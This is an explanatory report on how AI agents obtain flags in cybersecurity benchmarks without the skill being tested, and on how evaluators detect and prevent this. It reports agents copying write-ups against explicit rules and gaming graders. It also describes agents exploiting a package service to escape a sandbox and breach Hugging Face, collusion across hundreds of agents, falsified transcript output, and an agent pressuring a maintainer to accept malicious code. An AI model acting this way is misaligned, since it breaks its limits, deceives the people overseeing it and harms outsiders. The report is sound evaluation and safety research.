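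In a further experiment, D-CIPHER could search the web, and its score on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, Lee and colleagues counted 71 cases of what they call cheating. The agent copied the flag from a public source in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other 8. One agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from there. Some searches were legitimate, such as when an agent read general tutorials and then analysed the program itself.

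Looking up an answer during the test is different from having learned it in training, so this experiment doesn't measure contamination. It does show that many of the answers are online and could have entered the training data. The prompt may also have increased the number of answers the agent found, because it told the agent that its plan must start with a web search and gave an example plan that suggested looking for "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend this instruction as what human players do.

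### How often does recall explain a success?

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, human reviewers judged that models had recalled only nine of the 1,056 flags they recovered. That count would miss cases where a model remembered the method and then carried it out.

Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff can detect memory of either the target or its solution. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for four models on CyberGym, where the agent is given a description of a known flaw and must trigger it.

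| Model | Flaws disclosed before the cutoff | Flaws disclosed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 did worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant. However, the samples after the cutoff are small. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 8 of 142 newer flaws, so its true rate on them could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Without any description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws (3.5%), the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

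These results may not carry over to CTFs. The answer to a CyberGym task is an input that crashes a program, and for about two-thirds of the flaws the reference input is longer than 100 bytes. A short CTF flag printed in several write-ups is probably much easier for a model to memorize.

*PentestEval* (2025) made a similar comparison for nine models on separate stages of an attack and concluded that exposure to public vulnerability information had only a limited effect, but its figures are mixed. When models had to list a target's weaknesses, all nine did better on tasks with older vulnerabilities. GPT-4o's list, for example, overlapped with the experts' list by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the older ones and by 0.21 for the rest. When they had to write a working exploit, all nine did worse on the older ones. GPT-4o's success rate was 0.06 on those and 0.55 on the rest.

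Memory could explain the first result but hardly the second. The two groups also differ in more than age. The newer group includes flaws that nobody had disclosed or that never had a CVE entry. A model can't look these flaws up in a catalogue, so they are harder to list regardless of what it remembers. They may also be simpler to exploit.

In *AICrypto*, models solved the 85 CTF tasks with official solutions online no more often than the 65 without. Some of the 65 may have unofficial write-ups, though, which would hide any advantage from having seen a solution.

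Together, these studies make it unlikely that most successes on such tests come from memory. They don't rule out a substantial effect on old, much-discussed puzzles like those in NYU CTF Bench. The effect should also differ between models. Recall raises a score only on tasks the model would otherwise have failed, so the same leaked solutions could raise a weaker model's score more than a stronger one's. The comparisons by date all used models from 2025 or earlier.

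### Tasks newer than the training data

The simplest precaution is to use tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff. Cybench took its tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024 for this reason, and 73% of the vulnerabilities in the 2024 experiment with GPT-4 were newer than that model's cutoff.

Such tasks don't stay new for long. *PentestEval* reports that 136 of its 208 public CVEs were newer than the training cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 11 were newer than that of Qwen-Plus, whose training data ran to March 2025. Cybench's tasks were new for the models of early 2024, but the newest were about two years old when Mythos Preview solved all 40 in April 2026. Their dates no longer help rule out that the model remembered them, though they don't show that it did.

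The number of usable tasks shrinks in the same way, which is why the samples in the CyberGym comparison were so small. Comparing several models is harder still. The evaluator can either use only tasks newer than the latest training cutoff among them, which may leave very few, or give each model a different set of tasks, which may not be equally difficult.

### Live competitions

Live competitions provide a steady supply of new tasks. CTFtime listed 192 online events between January and August 2025, and at least 45 of them ran on CTFd, the platform that CTFusion connects to. Evaluators must avoid disturbing the human players. Lee and colleagues entered all their agents under one team account and submitted only the first correct flag for each task to the competition, while tracking each agent's progress separately.

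The main drawback of live competitions is that nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. An event lasts two or three days, and Lee and colleagues could not run each agent often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Once it ends, players start publishing solutions. A model released a year later has to enter a different competition, so a higher score may mean a better model or an easier event. Live competitions are therefore useful for checking whether a benchmark score holds up on new tasks, but poorly suited to tracking progress over time.

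### Private task sets

An evaluator can also write new tasks and keep them secret. Irregular keeps the multi-step attack scenarios in its *CyScenarioBench* private. It writes them by studying real incidents, working out the decisions the attackers faced, and building new simulated organisations around those decisions. Unlike a live competition, a private set lets the evaluator give the same tasks to successive models.

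When a task set is private, outsiders have to take the evaluator's word for its quality. Many mistakes in public sets were found only because other people could inspect the tasks. Lee and colleagues found problems in 26 of 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, including missing files that made some of them unsolvable. A private set may well have similar faults, and only its owner can look for them. Outsiders also can't judge how hard the tasks are, whether the grader accepts shortcuts, or whether a supposedly new scenario resembles a published one. This last question matters for CyScenarioBench, because a model may have read reports of the incidents behind it.

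Secrecy can also fail gradually, as each further test creates more copies of the tasks. To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, the evaluator must send the tasks there, and their secrecy then depends on how the developer stores and uses them.

One compromise is to keep tasks secret for a time and publish them later. The security company XBOW commissioned penetration-testing firms to write 104 original tasks, which it kept confidential at first and later released. It also put canary strings in the files, which are distinctive sequences of characters that developers can search for when they filter training data and that evaluators can use to check whether a model has seen the files. The strings keep the files out of training data only if the developer chooses to filter for them, and they don't help against a write-up that leaves the string out. A private evaluator could also let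 an independent reviewer inspect its tasks under a confidentiality agreement, which would catch some faults without making the tasks public.

### Rewritten versions of old tasks

Evaluators can reuse an existing task by changing its appearance but not its logic. The smallest such change is to remove names that a model might recognise. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* reports that one project anonymised 120 vulnerable systems this way, but notes that a model may still remember how to exploit the underlying flaw.

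In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 CTF tasks written in Python, 2 from Cybench and 14 from an older benchmark called InterCode, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. They wrote software that can rename everything in a program, insert loops, conditions and functions that do nothing, and add misleading comments. It can also run the result through an obfuscator, which makes code unreadable by encrypting its text and compressing the whole file. They used a reference solution to confirm that each version was still solvable. They then ran nine models in 13 configurations, five times each on every version, which gave 1,040 attempts for each kind of change.

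| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Everything renamed | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same, with everything renamed as well | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated, with or without other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

The models didn't depend on recognising familiar names, but the lower figures don't measure how much they had memorised, because the rewritten programs are also longer and messier. Reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens caused 97.9% of all failures, and submitting wrong flags caused only 1.1%. In one attempt on an obfuscated task, the model made a syntax error while unpacking the code and used up most of its token budget before fixing it. With a larger budget, some of the failed attempts would probably have succeeded.

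The obfuscated versions provide some evidence against the models having submitted flags from memory. A rewritten program behaves like the original and so has the same flag. A model that knew the flag and still recognised the task could therefore have submitted it without reading the code, but this rarely happened. Three of the 16 tasks only require the agent to run the program it is given, and the models solved nearly all versions of those. Without them, the success rate on the obfuscated versions falls to roughly 5% to 12%.

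The method needs the source code, and the current software handles only Python. Honarvar and colleagues also had to choose tasks that models could already solve within the budget. This excluded 16 of the 18 Cybench tasks with Python solutions, including the harder ones, where a remembered solution would help most. Rewriting the code also doesn't change how the task is solved, so a model that remembers the approach can still use it once it has understood the new code.

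### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The training data can't contain a solution to an undiscovered vulnerability, because nobody has written one. The model may have seen the program's code, but it has to find the flaw itself. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite and the open-ended search by Wang and colleagues both rely on this. In that search, GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which the researchers traced by hand to 7 separate zero-days, and GPT-5 produced 56, which they traced to 22. Both models found four of these zero-days. With the same high reasoning setting, GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym itself. This suggests that memory didn't create its lead there, although the comparison covers only two models.

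The software doesn't have to be new, because the nine zero-days that agents found by accident while working on the benchmark itself had been in the programs for at least 969 days on average.

Testing whether a model can find previously unknown flaws is the strongest control against contamination, but its results are the hardest to turn into a score. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so the evaluator can count the flaws the model found but can't calculate the share it missed. Someone also has to confirm each flaw, remove duplicates, check that it was unknown, and report it to the developers. Once the developers have fixed and published a flaw, it is no longer unknown, so testing the next model requires a different one.

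## How do agents get the answer without the skill being tested, and what prevents it?

An agent that remembers nothing about a task can still get the answer during the test. It may find a solution online or in a file the evaluator forgot to remove, or satisfy the grader in a way the evaluator didn't intend. Estimates of how often this happens range from 0.3% of all attempts to more than a third of all passes. Much of the difference comes from the agents' tools and instructions, and from what the researchers counted.

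### Leaked answers and loose graders

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide these shortcuts into two classes. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the intended task. Solution contamination can happen even when the task is newer than the model, because the agent can find the answer during the test.

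CAISI searched its old transcripts for both classes with an AI tool, and human reviewers confirmed each success it reported. On Cybench, agents had used their ordinary programming tools to look up walkthroughs, and sometimes copied the flag from one. CAISI lists four such successes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. These were 0.3% of the Cybench logs, which implies well over a thousand attempts.

Agents can also find answers without the internet. CAISI accidentally left one Cybench flag in a configuration file that the agents could open, and they found it.

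In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, 4.8% of the logs were false passes in which the model gamed the grader. In some of these, the model crashed the server with a generic overload attack. This passed because the grader checked only whether the server had reached a certain state, such as no longer responding, and models could cause that state in more than one way. Several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found, so repairing a few graders would probably remove many of the false passes.

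Both percentages are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. They are also shares of all attempts, including failed ones, so shortcuts accounted for a larger share of the passes.

Unsuccessful shortcuts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the task, and none guessed correctly. On CVE-Bench, some agents weakened their own copy of the target's code, which had no effect on the real server. Such attempts don't inflate scores, but counting them as cheating gives a much higher rate than counting only false passes.

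### Twenty-two models under three prompts

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode tested whether telling agents not to take shortcuts makes a difference. They ran 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, 13 of which are cryptography puzzles. Each agent had a command line, Python, and tools for searching and reading the web, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, whichever came first.

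Every model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention shortcuts. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without looking for the flag in the task's infrastructure or searching the internet for the solution. The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that the evaluators were watching for them and that a correct flag obtained in any of those ways would count as a failure.

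The researchers audited all 1,518 transcripts with an AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human review. They counted it as a shortcut when an agent either looked for published solutions on the web or searched its own machine for the flag or the evaluator's files. Research into general techniques didn't count. They excluded Grok 4.20's run under the standard prompt because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything.

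| Prompt | Tasks with an attempted shortcut | Passes | Passes involving a shortcut | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 |
| Standard (21 models) | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 |

Under the baseline prompt, 21 of the 22 models attempted a shortcut. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, took none under any prompt, but it passed only 2 of its 69 attempts.

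The grader recorded a pass for both models, although their shortcuts replaced very different amounts of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter in a web challenge. It then searched for the challenge by name, found a write-up with the trick it had missed, and finished the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a reverse-engineering puzzle for about 37 messages before it recognised the competition and downloaded the official solutions, one of which contained the flag.

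### Why this rate is so much higher than CAISI's

The gap is partly due to different denominators, because 37.1% is a share of passes and CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all attempts. As a share of all attempts, the Dreadnode figure would be 78 of 506, or 15%. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an earlier audit, the Meerkat study, which found shortcuts in 16 of 464 successful Cybench transcripts (3.4%). That figure is also a share of passes, so it is directly comparable with the 37.1%, and it is less than a tenth as large.

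The Dreadnode agents had purpose-built web tools, while the agents that CAISI caught reached the web through general programming tools. The baseline prompt also had no rule against searching, though other evaluators may include one by default. Such a rule seems to matter a lot, since adding the standard one cut the passes involving shortcuts from 78 to 30. CAISI's sample was also older and included models, such as GPT-4o, that were much less capable as agents.

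The counting rules were also broader. Kouremetis and colleagues counted shortcuts even on tasks the agent failed, which raises the 33.0% figure for attempts but does not affect the 37.1%, which covers only passes. They also counted a search as a shortcut if the query asked for a write-up or named the competition, even if it returned nothing useful. The 78 passes therefore probably include some in which the agent searched, found nothing useful and solved the task by itself.

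### Is a search that nobody forbade cheating?

Under the baseline prompt, the models were allowed to use all their tools, including the search engine the evaluators had given them. Human penetration testers look things up all the time, so it seems unfair to call a model dishonest for doing the same. The baseline figures are therefore a poor measure of a model's willingness to break rules.

The runs with an explicit rule are better evidence about that. In seven transcripts under the severe prompt and one under the standard prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. In one of these, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up, noted that it should not read it, worked without it for about 80 messages, and then read it.

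For measurement, though, a copied solution invalidates the pass whether or not a rule forbade copying, as Hamin and Edelman's definition implies. Penetration testers usually look up a technique or a known flaw, and when they attack an unfamiliar system, there is no write-up of the exact solution to find. In a test of attacks on known flaws, however, an evaluator could reasonably allow the model to search and count the pass.

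### Nineteen passes, eight of them clean

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the clean solve rate, the share of tasks an agent passed with no sign of a shortcut. This gives readers some assurance that the model earned its credited successes. However, the clean solve rate can be a less accurate estimate of skill than the raw pass rate.

Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. Under the baseline prompt, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks (a pass rate of 83%), but only 8 cleanly (a clean solve rate of 35%). Kouremetis and colleagues describe the score as inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard prompt, it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly. The model could evidently solve most of these puzzles, but in the baseline run it had often looked up the answer instead. The clean solve rate counts the 11 tainted passes as failures, although the model might have solved those tasks without looking up the answers.

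The same thing happened with several other models. Each cell below gives the passes out of 23, with the clean ones in brackets.

| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |

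GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks at baseline, but only 2 of those passes were clean, the most extreme ratio in the study. When a rule was in place, it solved 9 tasks cleanly.

The 21 models with valid runs under all three prompts had a total of 205 baseline passes, 130 of them clean. Under the standard prompt, the same models had 204 passes, 174 of them clean. If 174 is the minimum the models could have passed unaided, the raw baseline score was too high by at most 31 passes and the clean count too low by at least 44. Removing the tainted passes therefore introduced a larger error than leaving them in.

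On some tasks the raw score was misleading. Three cryptography puzzles produced 20 passes under the baseline prompt, none of them clean. Under the two stricter prompts, the models had one clean pass in 129 attempts at the same puzzles. A web challenge called frog-waf also had no clean passes among its six at baseline, but models later solved it cleanly eight times. The baseline transcripts alone were not enough to tell which of these tasks were too hard for the models.

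These results come from one run per model, task and prompt. On tasks where no shortcut occurred, Kouremetis and colleagues found that the outcome changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. They conclude that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance. Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean passes to 20 is far outside that margin, but many of the smaller differences between models are within it. Opus 4.8's fall from 20 to 14 under the severe prompt also exceeds the margin. The warning may have led the model to do less legitimate research, but with 22 models, we should expect an occasional large swing by chance.

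Besides blocking shortcuts, the stricter prompts may have made the models try harder. On two cryptography puzzles where agents rarely tried shortcuts, clean passes still rose from 7 to 15 and from 4 to 11 between the baseline and severe prompts. If the models did try harder, part of the increase from 130 to 174 did not come from giving up shortcuts.

Developers' own scores are open to similar doubts. Four of the seven developers in the study publish cybersecurity evaluations, but Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of them reports checking the results for shortcuts.

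### Rules, repairs and restricted networks

A rule in the prompt takes almost no effort to add, and in the Dreadnode experiment it prevented most false passes. Under the severe prompt, 14 models had no tainted passes, while the other eight had at least one. With the rule, the number of tasks with web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number with searches of the agent's own machine rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched their machines under the baseline prompt did so under the severe one. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to rely on a prompt alone.

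Removing a leaked file closes that leak for every model, but only if the evaluator knows about it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that were exposed to shortcuts, 19 of them because of hidden state or faults in the evaluation pipeline. The paper recommends keeping the grader's files away from the agent, generating new secret test data for each run, and clearing everything left over between runs. Several agents completed exposed tasks without taking the shortcut, so a clean transcript from one model does not prove that the task is sound, because another model may take it.

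Graders also need fixing. The later version of CVE-Bench closes several loopholes, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite work that cut the benchmark's overestimate of performance by 33%. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) points out that many benchmarks run their tests in the same environment that the agent has been modifying. The agent may therefore be able to interfere with its own grading.

Evaluators often have to secure a test against a model stronger than any they have used before. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an automated method that alternates between attacking a grader and repairing it. On 102 command-line tasks, repairs made with a weaker model substantially reduced the success of three stronger attackers, even when the attackers could read the grader's code, and honest solutions still passed. However, the tasks were not about security,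 and a model trained to find software flaws may be harder to stop.

Cutting off the internet is the surest way to stop an agent from looking up a write-up, but it makes the test less realistic and blocks downloads of tools that agents often need. CAISI allowed internet access on a coding benchmark so that agents could install software, and some of them downloaded a newer version of the program they were supposed to fix. A common compromise is to block the open internet and let agents install software through an internal service that holds copies of approved packages, though the restriction then depends on that service being secure.

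### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used this compromise for its internal runs of ExploitGym, but it failed in July 2026. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to this first statement, they obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database.

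Two accounts published in August suggest a different motive for the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents already had the correct flag, because it was easy to work out from the benchmark's public code. But some had also read about ExploitGym's second check, in which an AI judge decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if it also passes this check. The agents kept looking for ways around the check, which led to much of the intrusion. OpenAI's internal grader didn't include the check, so the intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores.

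Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The test was therefore unsound before any agent reached Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could find and exploit a vulnerability itself, but the internal grader would also have accepted a flag worked out from public code, which is no evidence of that skill. It is unknown whether any reported score was wrong. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that the investigators didn't examine the agents' final submissions, and that most runs ended before the agents had settled on an approach.

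The attempts had also stopped being independent. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. This collaboration could raise scores, because an agent could succeed using others' discoveries. It could also lower them, because some agents risked or wrecked their own attempts in order to gather information for the rest, and a grader would have recorded the resulting failures as ordinary ones.

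Even the transcripts were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands. In every case the researchers noticed, the agent was making a small, obvious test of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler falsification.

Unsolvable tasks contributed a great deal to this. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. The two figures are compatible because an agent can sometimes get the flag through a different flaw. The instructions allowed only the intended flaw, so an agent with an impossible task could succeed only by breaking the rules.

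Impossible tasks also make scores lower than they should be. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the whole benchmark. If 35% of the tasks are impossible as set, those successes are 27% of the solvable tasks.

The agents had clear instructions and discussed them at length, so instructions alone were not enough here. Different wording and a different scaffold might still have helped. OpenAI later measured how often its models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the scaffold and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a few could still try even at a very low rate.

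The intrusion was better evidence of offensive skill than the benchmark score. Agents that couldn't complete their assigned puzzles found unknown flaws in real software and broke into a company's production systems. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that cheating and competence in security tests come from the same underlying capability. The incident supports their argument, but it involved hundreds of cooperating agents with a very large computing budget, whereas the benchmark was meant to test one agent at a time.

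OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package service from that research environment. High-risk runs must now take place in virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during tool-using evaluations, and is training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

### The AISI incident

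AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models attempted one or other of two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

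AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in one of its 35 runs. These fractions don't reliably estimate how often each model would behave this way, because the runs influenced one another. For example, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

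This also damaged the test, because later agents had resources that earlier ones lacked. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the permitted scope. Failure in those runs is weak evidence of a lack of skill. The exercise was meant to compare a new range with an existing one, and either fault could have made one range look easier or harder than it was. False passes are less of a worry than in OpenAI's runs, because the most serious of the unsanctioned actions failed.

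The prompt didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, and its evaluators will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Because impossible tasks caused so much trouble in both incidents, the solvability checks may do as much to prevent shortcuts as the network controls.

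### How secure does a test environment have to be?

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish protections that depend on the agent's good behaviour from those built into the environment. They think current benchmarks rely almost entirely on the first kind, a poor choice for a test of how well the agent attacks systems. They want the environment to be more secure than the target. If the target is a carefully checked cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux machine, breaking out of the test may be easier than solving it.

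One proposal for checking an environment is to tell an agent to cheat and give it a fixed budget, for example $10,000. If the agent fails to cheat within that budget, the evaluator treats the environment as secure enough for tests that cost less. Another part of the proposal is to hide random values in places an honest agent has no reason to look. If an agent reproduces one of these values, it has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, and evaluators can't trust its score.

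Abdelnabi and colleagues say the budget test makes environments harder to exploit but does not guarantee that they are secure. The OpenAI incident suggests that the test can easily underestimate the danger. In that incident, agents used a shared service to pool the computing budgets of hundreds of separate runs, so an environment that could withstand any one agent might still have failed against the group.

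## How can evaluators tell whether a success was earned?

No test environment is completely secure, so evaluators also need to check how agents obtained the flags they submit. The grader can't do this, because the flag is the same whether the agent broke into the server, opened a leftover file or copied a write-up.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes two runs that count as solved even though neither agent solved the task as intended. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download and run a program, but the test machine couldn't reach the site that hosted it. The agent never ran the program, but it remarked that the puzzle was "well-known" and gave the correct flag. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the web server it was meant to attack, so it found the flag in a write-up in the competition organisers' public code repository. An honest agent would have failed both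 tasks, and evaluators would have learned just as little from its failures, because it couldn't reach the material it needed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the setup changed slightly. Shortcuts therefore matter even though real attackers take them too. In a security test, an agent that copied a write-up would fail if the setup changed, but one that got in through a flaw other than the assigned one, as agents often did on ExploitGym, might still succeed.

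### Reviewing transcripts

People can't read every transcript in full. The transcripts that Kouremetis and colleagues audited contain about 168,000 messages. Evaluators therefore have AI models read the transcripts first and people review the doubtful cases.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, describes a common procedure. It advises evaluators to settle the purpose of the review, organise the transcripts, and read some by hand before automating anything. Transcripts worth reading include successes that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by a model that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The evaluators then turn their general question into signs they can look for, build an automated detector, and test it against human labels before using its results.

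CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a detector that flags too much, such as every internet search or every success that differs from the expected solution. Removing false alarms later is easier than finding cases the detector missed. CAISI also runs several reviewer models on each transcript and uses their disagreements to find unclear rules. The reviewers were much more reliable when given the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook legitimate CTF solutions for shortcuts, because the puzzles hide flags in so many ways.

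METR (2025) tested such monitors on software and research tasks. At a false alarm rate of 5% on clean transcripts, the best caught 80% to 90% of the shortcuts and other problem behaviours that human reviewers had confirmed.

Whether a monitor is accurate enough depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose it catches 85% of the attempts that contain a shortcut and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If 100 of 1,000 attempts contain a shortcut, it raises 85 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If only 10 do, it raises eight or nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. People therefore need to confirm the alarms before anyone changes a score.

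Missed cases are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to open a transcript that the monitor passed. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the passed transcripts too. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge missed more shortcuts in transcripts of over 100 messages, and their average transcript was longer than that, so they added their pattern-matching program.

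Because shortcuts in failed attempts don't inflate a score, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to begin by counting them separately for passes and failures.

Transcripts can also reveal undeserved failures. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Without those 25, the average share of tasks that an agent could complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

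### How CTF-ABACUS traces a flag

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* introduces CTF-ABACUS, a method that involves looking for an attack that could explain how the agent got the flag. Most reviewers look for signs of a shortcut instead.

The software first puts the agents' actions in order. The agents ran in D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner delegates work to other agents, so the software inserts those agents' actions at the point where the planner handed over the work. This gives a sequence *T* = (*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where each step *e*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) consists of an action and its output.

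An AI judge then labels each step with a technique and a phase of the attack. The phases come from a published standard for penetration testing and run from preparation through intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis and exploitation to post-exploitation (what an attacker does after getting in).

Next, the method locates the first step that genuinely exploits the target (*ξ*) and the first appearance of the flag (*f*). Software can read *f* directly from the transcript, but the AI judge has to decide which step is *ξ*. The method then determines the flag's origin from these two events and from where the flag appeared.

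| Where the flag first appeared | Label |
|---|---|
| On the target, after a real exploitation | Genuine solve |
| On the target, with no exploitation before it | Undemonstrated exploit |
| In an outside source, such as a website | Looked up |
| Only in the agent's own reasoning | Sent to human reviewers |

On the invented firm's web server, the flag counts as a genuine solve if the agent gets past the login at step 30 and reads the flag on the administrator's page at step 34. If the agent finds the flag at step 6 in a file that anybody could open, it counts as an undemonstrated exploit, even if the agent later breaks in properly.

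The human reviewers classified 127 flags. They judged that the agent had worked out 115 by reasoning, without running anything that produced the flag. Nine came from memory, one had leaked into the material given to the agent, one was a lucky guess, and one remained unclear.

### What the method found

The researchers applied CTF-ABACUS to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 tasks from four benchmarks. Agents recovered the flag in 1,056 attempts. An executed attack supported 72.9% of these flags, human reviewers accepted another 10.9% as derived by reasoning, and the other 16.2% had neither kind of support. The share supported by an executed attack ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the highest-scoring benchmark.

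In 151 of the roughly 171 unsupported cases, the target exposed the flag without an attack. Only 17 involved memory (nine) or an outside source the agent looked up (eight). Kouremetis and colleagues found far more lookups, but their agents had purpose-built search tools. On this evidence, cutting off internet access would not prevent most unsupported cases.

Counting only executed attacks lowers the six models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%, apparently in percentage points, since a relative drop would have to average about 27%. The strict count treats the 115 derived flags as failures, although people had checked the reasoning behind them. A model that decodes a message by reasoning alone has arguably shown the skill that the puzzle tests. Crediting those flags would reduce the average drop from about 20 points to about 12.

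The models' order also changed. The rank correlation between the original and checked scores was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Every model lost a similar amount, so two models could swap places only if their original scores were within about five points of each other. Small gaps on a leaderboard therefore shouldn't be given much weight, but the result gives little reason to think that some of these models gained much more from unearned flags than others.

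The size of the drop depended more on the benchmark than on the model. The average drop was 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode, so evaluators shouldn't apply a correction measured on one benchmark to another.

Removing bad tasks wouldn't solve the problem either, because the same task can test one model's skill while another model finds the flag without an attack, depending on where each looks first. On 40.3% of the 196 tasks where at least one model recovered the flag, some recoveries involved an executed attack and others did not. Only five tasks exposed the flag to all six models.

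### How reliable are the labels?

Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately labelled every attempt. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models tested, so the judges saw only actions and outputs when labelling the steps, which should limit favouritism towards related models. The headline figures are based on Opus 4.8's labels.

Security researchers then rechecked 92 cases without seeing the method's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of genuine solve and 86.7% of its verdicts of undemonstrated exploit. The second figure is less certain. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, it contained only about 15 verdicts of undemonstrated exploit, and the researchers disagreed with two of them.

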